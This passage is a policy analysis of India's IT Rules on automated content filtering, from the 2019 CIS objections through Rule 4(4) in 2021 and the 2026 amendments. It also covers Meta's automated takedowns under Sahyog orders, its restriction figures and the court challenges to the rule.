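Some evidence now suggests that automation can do better than human reviewers. According to San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*, Meta's newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* adds that the company will rely primarily on AI only where it has consistently outperformed existing systems in all tests. For adult sexual solicitation, Meta's results would meet the "more accurate" half of the submission's condition. They do not show whether the system is equally fair to people who write in Tamil-English, and they are not relevant to defamation. Requiring a human to decide every case now looks too strict for some categories, but it remains sensible where the answer depends on facts outside the post.

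### Small services and the 2019 alternatives

Grover and colleagues also objected to the cost. They wrote that only the largest companies had used automated filtering on social media and that smaller services would presumably be unable to afford it, but they gave no figures. Choudhary and Sugathan made the same point, drawing on Engstrom and Feamster's study. Like Grover and Thomas, they expected the burden to strengthen Facebook and Google, which could pay for the tools and the lawyers.

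The software has since become less of an obstacle. Bramhecha and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors with 14.5 gigabytes of memory each, and released their model publicly. The objection now applies more to staff than to software, because a small forum would still have to pay people to check flagged content, answer appeals and give legal advice.

Grover and colleagues ended the submission's discussion of filtering with three alternatives for dealing with false news. They suggested these as subjects for research and warned that all three raised concerns.

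- **User filtering.** Users would agree on standards and enforce them together, an idea they took from a paper by Ivar Hartmann. Users do not share the same values, so agreement would be difficult on hate speech in particular. They might also filter too much, and Hartmann's example was a campaign against breastfeeding pictures. People would still need a way to challenge removals.
- **Self-regulation.** Platforms would go on setting their own rules, as Facebook and Google already did. The drawback is that large companies may moderate to suit their business strategy. Grover and colleagues wanted them to publish data on how far public posts spread, disclose their moderation procedures in detail, and give the public access to data on what their algorithms take in and produce.
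- **Co-regulation.** Government, companies and civil society would develop common standards, perhaps a code combining the other two approaches. The submission gives no specific drawback for this option, and it leaves open who would enforce such a code.

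## What happened under the 2021 rules and the 2026 amendments

On 25 February 2021 the ministry issued the IT Rules, 2021. Their filtering provision, Rule 4(4), covered fewer companies and much less content than the 2018 draft. In 2026 the ministry amended Rule 4(4) to make filtering compulsory for those companies.

### Rule 4(4) and the 2018 draft

| | Draft Rule 3(9), 2018 | Rule 4(4), as issued in 2021 |
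|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every intermediary | Significant social media intermediaries, meaning social media services with more than five million registered users in India |
| How strictly | "Shall deploy" tools | Shall "endeavour" to deploy them |
| What content | Anything "unlawful" | Depictions of rape, child sexual abuse material, and copies of content the service has already removed under a Rule 3(1)(d) order |
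| Safeguards | "Appropriate controls", undefined | Proportionality to free speech and privacy, human oversight, periodic review of the tools, and a notice to anyone who tries to open the removed content |

The word "endeavour" required only best efforts at filtering, so a company whose tools missed something could make a good case that it had complied. The third category covers whatever content the authorities have already ordered a service to remove under Rule 3(1)(d), and has no subject limit of its own.

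Rule 6 lets the government impose Rule 4's duties on any other intermediary, even one below the size threshold, if it thinks the service creates a material risk to interests such as public order or the security of the state. Sarkar and colleagues, including Grover, wanted Rule 6 deleted, partly because the government could use it against a small service known for dissenting speech.

### The 2021 assessment

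CIS had wanted the 2018 clause deleted, but in 2021 Grover and his co-authors cautiously welcomed the narrower scope and proposed changes to Rule 4(4) instead.

They still objected to how the ministry used its powers. The Act treats intermediaries as a single category, so in their view the ministry could not create a class of large services with extra duties. They approved of the distinction but wanted Parliament to make it. They also cited a news report that law ministry advisers had thought the rules went beyond the Act. The report was based on documents obtained under the Right to Information Act.

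Sarkar and colleagues accepted that hash matching may work for child sexual abuse material, because large collections of known files exist. They extended the argument to sexual violence, citing the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba on filtering content that is "predetermined to be unlawful". The argument holds only for known files, because with new footage a tool would have to distinguish a recording of a crime from a scene in a film.

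They wanted companies to work with law enforcement and child-rights organisations. They also cited a 2011 report in which Frank La Rue, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, called for precise laws and an independent oversight body.

They found the safeguards in Rule 4(4) too weak. The proportionality requirement was too broad to serve as a benchmark for a tool. Companies had to review a tool's accuracy but did not have to restore posts removed by mistake, and the rule gave users no right to challenge a removal. They praised Rule 4(8), which requires notice, reasons and a chance to dispute a decision. But by their description it covers removals under a company's terms of use or on its own initiative, so it probably would not help someone whose post was removed for matching content covered by an earlier order.

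They wanted users to have a right to challenge mistaken removals, companies to document how their tools work and what rights the tools might violate, and the results of the periodic reviews to be public.

They did not separately discuss copies of content removed under an order, which has since become the most contested part of the rule. A KU Leuven blog post that the Centre for Internet and Society (2021) republished did raise the issue. It argued that companies already had a record of complying too readily with takedown notices, and that automated matching would extend those decisions to more posts.

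The 2021 assessment has five authors and predates the 2026 amendments, so it does not show what Grover himself thinks of Rule 4(4), especially the current version.

### The 2026 amendments

The amendments, officially G.S.R. 120(E) of 10 February 2026 according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Corrigenda* (2026), came into force on 20 February. They removed the word "endeavour" from Rule 4(4), so large services must now "deploy appropriate technical measures", according to a law-firm summary that quotes the old and new wording, Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. A second summary, Mondaq's *MeitY notifies IT Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment Rules*, also describes the new duty as mandatory. A company that does not filter risks losing its safe harbour. Rule 4(4) is now as strict as the 2018 draft, but it still applies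 to fewer companies and requires them to look for a narrower range of content.

The amendments also cut the time for complying with a government takedown order from 36 hours to three and introduced duties for "synthetically generated information", which is broadly content that AI has made or altered. Before publishing a post, a large service must ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. Knowingly permitting synthetic content that breaks the rules may count as a failure of due diligence.

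Rule 3(3) adds a duty for intermediaries whose services let people create or spread synthetic content. According to the law firm JSA (2026), they must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful synthetic content. The definition of synthetic content excludes uses that only improve things like accessibility, translation or quality without changing the substance.

Rule 3(3) is closer to what Grover opposed than matching copies is. Whether a video is synthetic is a question of fact, although a tool may get it wrong. Deciding whether a synthetic video is unlawful often requires legal judgment, and there may be no earlier order to settle the matter. If somebody posts an AI-generated clip of a businesswoman emptying her firm's safe, a tool may correctly detect that the clip is artificial but be unable to distinguish defamation from satire.

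### Sahyog and automatic compliance

Police and other agencies send takedown orders to platforms through Sahyog, the home ministry portal that the Karnataka High Court upheld in the X Corp case. Authorised police officers can use it to issue orders in bulk and deal directly with companies, according to The Wire's *India now among countries where Facebook, Instagram can automatically restrict content*.

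In 2023, as Sinha explains in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (2026), the government authorised federal and state agencies to issue notices under Rule 3(1)(d) for content they consider unlawful under any Indian statute. Sinha, who edited the 2021 CIS assessment, contrasts this with section 69A, which limits blocking to a few constitutional grounds and requires reasoned written orders and a chance for the affected speaker to be heard. The government amended Rule 3(1)(d) with effect from 15 November 2025, and Digital India, a government site, describes the changes as safeguards to make removals transparent, proportionate and accountable.

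*How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, normally reviews such orders. Staff first check whether the post breaks Meta's own rules. If it does not, lawyers consider whether the order is valid and the content unlawful, and Meta then carries out a human rights assessment. Meta may refuse an order or ask for clarification. The page also describes an exception for cases where a country's law obliges the company to restrict content automatically and at scale.

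India now falls under that exception. On 25 April 2026 The Hindu, citing a source at Meta, reported that India had joined the "limited countries" where the company does this, according to *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* by the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Iyer wrote in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (2026) that Meta has also reportedly connected its systems to Sahyog, so that software carries out orders without employee review.

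One kind of automation therefore carries out an order against a post that an official has identified, and another searches for copies of that post. The three-hour deadline leaves Meta little time for its normal review of the original post, and possibly nobody reviews the copies.

The government disputes part of this. In August 2026 its fact-checking unit called an article misleading, according to News On Air's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). The article claimed that Meta had automated blocking to meet the three-hour deadline and that blocks had surged during protests in Delhi. Meta has since confirmed that it restricts content automatically under Indian law, but attributes this mainly to the duty to block copies. So the unit may have been right about the deadline, but any suggestion that blocking was not automated would be wrong.

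### Meta's figures

Meta restricted 1,090 items in India in the second half of 2022, about 28,000 in the first half of 2025 and 41,400 in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it restricted 5.44 million, roughly 131 times as many as in the previous six months. The early 2025 figure comes from Surya and Usmani, in *Blocked, never told why*, and the others come from Fathima Zahra H, in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*.

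Meta says most of the 2026 restrictions resulted from automated compliance, not from a corresponding rise in orders. Sinha reports that the company described the restricted posts as "100% identical copies" and said it was still refining the system.

The number of orders supports Meta's explanation. The government sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026. If every one had gone to Meta, and the two periods had matched exactly, they would equal only 5.5% of Meta's count. The comparison is rough, because one address may lead to an account with many posts, but it leaves a great deal for copying to explain. (Iyer gives a lower figure of nearly 200,000 removal orders for the same months, perhaps because one order can list several addresses.)

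Figures from other countries and companies support the same conclusion. Indonesia, where Meta also blocks content automatically, had 20.6 million restrictions in the same half-year. South Korea came third with about 410,000. India and Indonesia together accounted for 96% of the worldwide total, so the count mostly reflects where Meta blocks content automatically. Indian government requests to Google rose by 61% to 4,006, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny*. That is far smaller than Meta's 131-fold increase, although Google's figure counts requests and Meta's counts items. X publishes no comparable statistics, according to Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026).

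The total does not separate lawful posts from unlawful ones, so a million reposts of a scam would count the same as a million reposts of a cartoon. Comparing 2025 with 2026 also cannot isolate the effect of filtering, because the volume of orders, the deadline and the duty to match copies all changed within a short time.

The count is also a poor test of Grover's 2019 prediction, which was about an open-ended search for unlawful content. Under Rule 4(4), Meta searches for copies of material an authority has already ordered it to remove. This answers much of the objection to private companies judging what is unlawful, but it makes official mistakes more harmful, since one wrong order can now remove thousands of posts.

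Even when the tool correctly identifies a copy, it may delete a post that is lawful in its context. For example, if the police order the network to delete a false accusation of theft, the tool may also delete an identical screenshot that the accused woman posted to deny it.

### The government's account and SFLC.in's

The government says its orders mostly target serious crime. Its fact-checking unit said most of the unlawful content flagged over the previous two years by the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a central government agency, concerned transnational financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children.

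That statement covers only a small part of the orders. State authorities flagged more than 244,000 of the addresses sent between March and July, or over 82%, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). The central agency's notices are among the rest.

Child abuse material also cannot explain Meta's 5.44 million. It breaks Meta's own rules, and Meta leaves content removed under those rules out of its report on local law. Meta's separate count of that material is similar only by coincidence. The company acted on 5.3 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in India in the same half-year and detected over 98% of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

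Fathima Zahra H reports that Meta's own list of what it restricted under Indian law in early 2026 includes online gaming, AI-generated depictions of public figures, threats to India's sovereignty, gender-based harassment and content promoting communal hostility, but she gives no breakdown. Meta's *India* gives a partial breakdown for the second half of 2025, before the 2026 amendments. More than 22,000 of the 41,400 items, over half, were restricted under court orders about AI-generated content concerning local politicians, though a deepfake of a politician may well be unlawful.

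Surya and Usmani report a different pattern from SFLC.in, the digital-rights group where Choudhary and Sugathan worked. SFLC.in found that most of the content taken down after the 2026 youth protests was political. The sentence reporting this doesn't include the number of posts or how SFLC.in chose them, so the finding is weak evidence about takedowns in general.

SFLC.in's other work shows what kind of material it collects. By mid-October, its Free Speech Tracker had logged over 200 removed posts connected with protests demanding the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner. *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), also by SFLC.in, describes restrictions on journalists, opposition politicians and people sharing jokes and memes. A collection of posts about protests is good evidence that platforms removed political speech, but it cannot show what share of all removals was political, because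 such posts will be mostly political whatever else the platforms remove.

The dates do not match either. Meta's figure of 5.44 million covers January to June, while SFLC.in's letter to Meta, *Representation regarding content moderation practices, account restrictions, and transparency*, lists cases from 20 July 2026 onwards, and the election protests came in October. The letter also includes a case in which an automated system temporarily restricted a viral video posted by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. That restriction is hard to explain as deliberate suppression of the opposition.

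Police have also tried to remove posts by the groups that document takedowns. According to York (2026), in *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced*, X told SFLC.in on 3 November that the Delhi Police had requested action against 42 web addresses, including posts or accounts belonging to SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation.

### Disputed matches and the court challenges

The most direct challenge to Meta's claim of identical copies is a petition in the Delhi High Court. Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, filed it on 25 November 2026 against the government and Meta. He asks the court to strike down Rule 4(4), as Thapliyal reported in *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking* (2026).

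Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta made a series of the organisation's posts unavailable in India. They included birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes featuring Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the lower house. Meta later restored some of them. According to the petition, all the posts had in common was Gandhi's name or photograph, and Jain alleges that Meta's systems used these as keywords, as Jha reports in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*.

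If Jain is right, the tool went well beyond Rule 4(4), which covers only "exactly identical" content. But an official may instead have ordered the removal of one post containing a widely used photograph of Gandhi. A tool that compared only the photograph would then have found an exact match in every greeting that used it. Officials may also have issued separate orders against some of the posts. The court would need the original orders and Meta's matching records to determine which explanation is correct.

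LiveLaw, a legal news site, has brought its own challenge to Rule 4(4) after Instagram took down its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. The Delhi High Court issued notice in that case on 19 November. Instagram also restricted the account of Satish Acharya, a political cartoonist, from September to October. These cases show that automated systems restricted journalism and political comment that looks lawful, but like Grover's own examples from 2019, they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Meta says it tries to test and audit automatic restrictions for accuracy, but the page where it says this includes no results.

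Users have little information for contesting a restriction. The notice on a removed post attributes the removal to Meta's automated systems and the IT Rules, according to Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party*. Meta advises people to ask the regulator whether they can appeal. In most countries it also tells them which authority requested the restriction, but India is one of seven places where it does not, mainly because of "legal obligations and regulatory considerations", according to Meta's *Content Restrictions*. X, by contrast, told a film critic that the ministry had requested the restriction of his satirical post.

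Someone who posted a copy is even worse off, because the original order may never have mentioned their post. In 2021, Sarkar and colleagues proposed a right to challenge mistaken removals, which would have helped such users, particularly if it had required the company to identify the order that led to the match.

Meta opposed Jain's petition on 3 December. It argued that he should first have gone to its grievance officer, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026). Its lawyer, Arvind Datar, added that the challenge to the law itself was a matter between Jain and the central government, as Biswas reported in *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC* (2026). The court will next hear the case on 18 January 2027.
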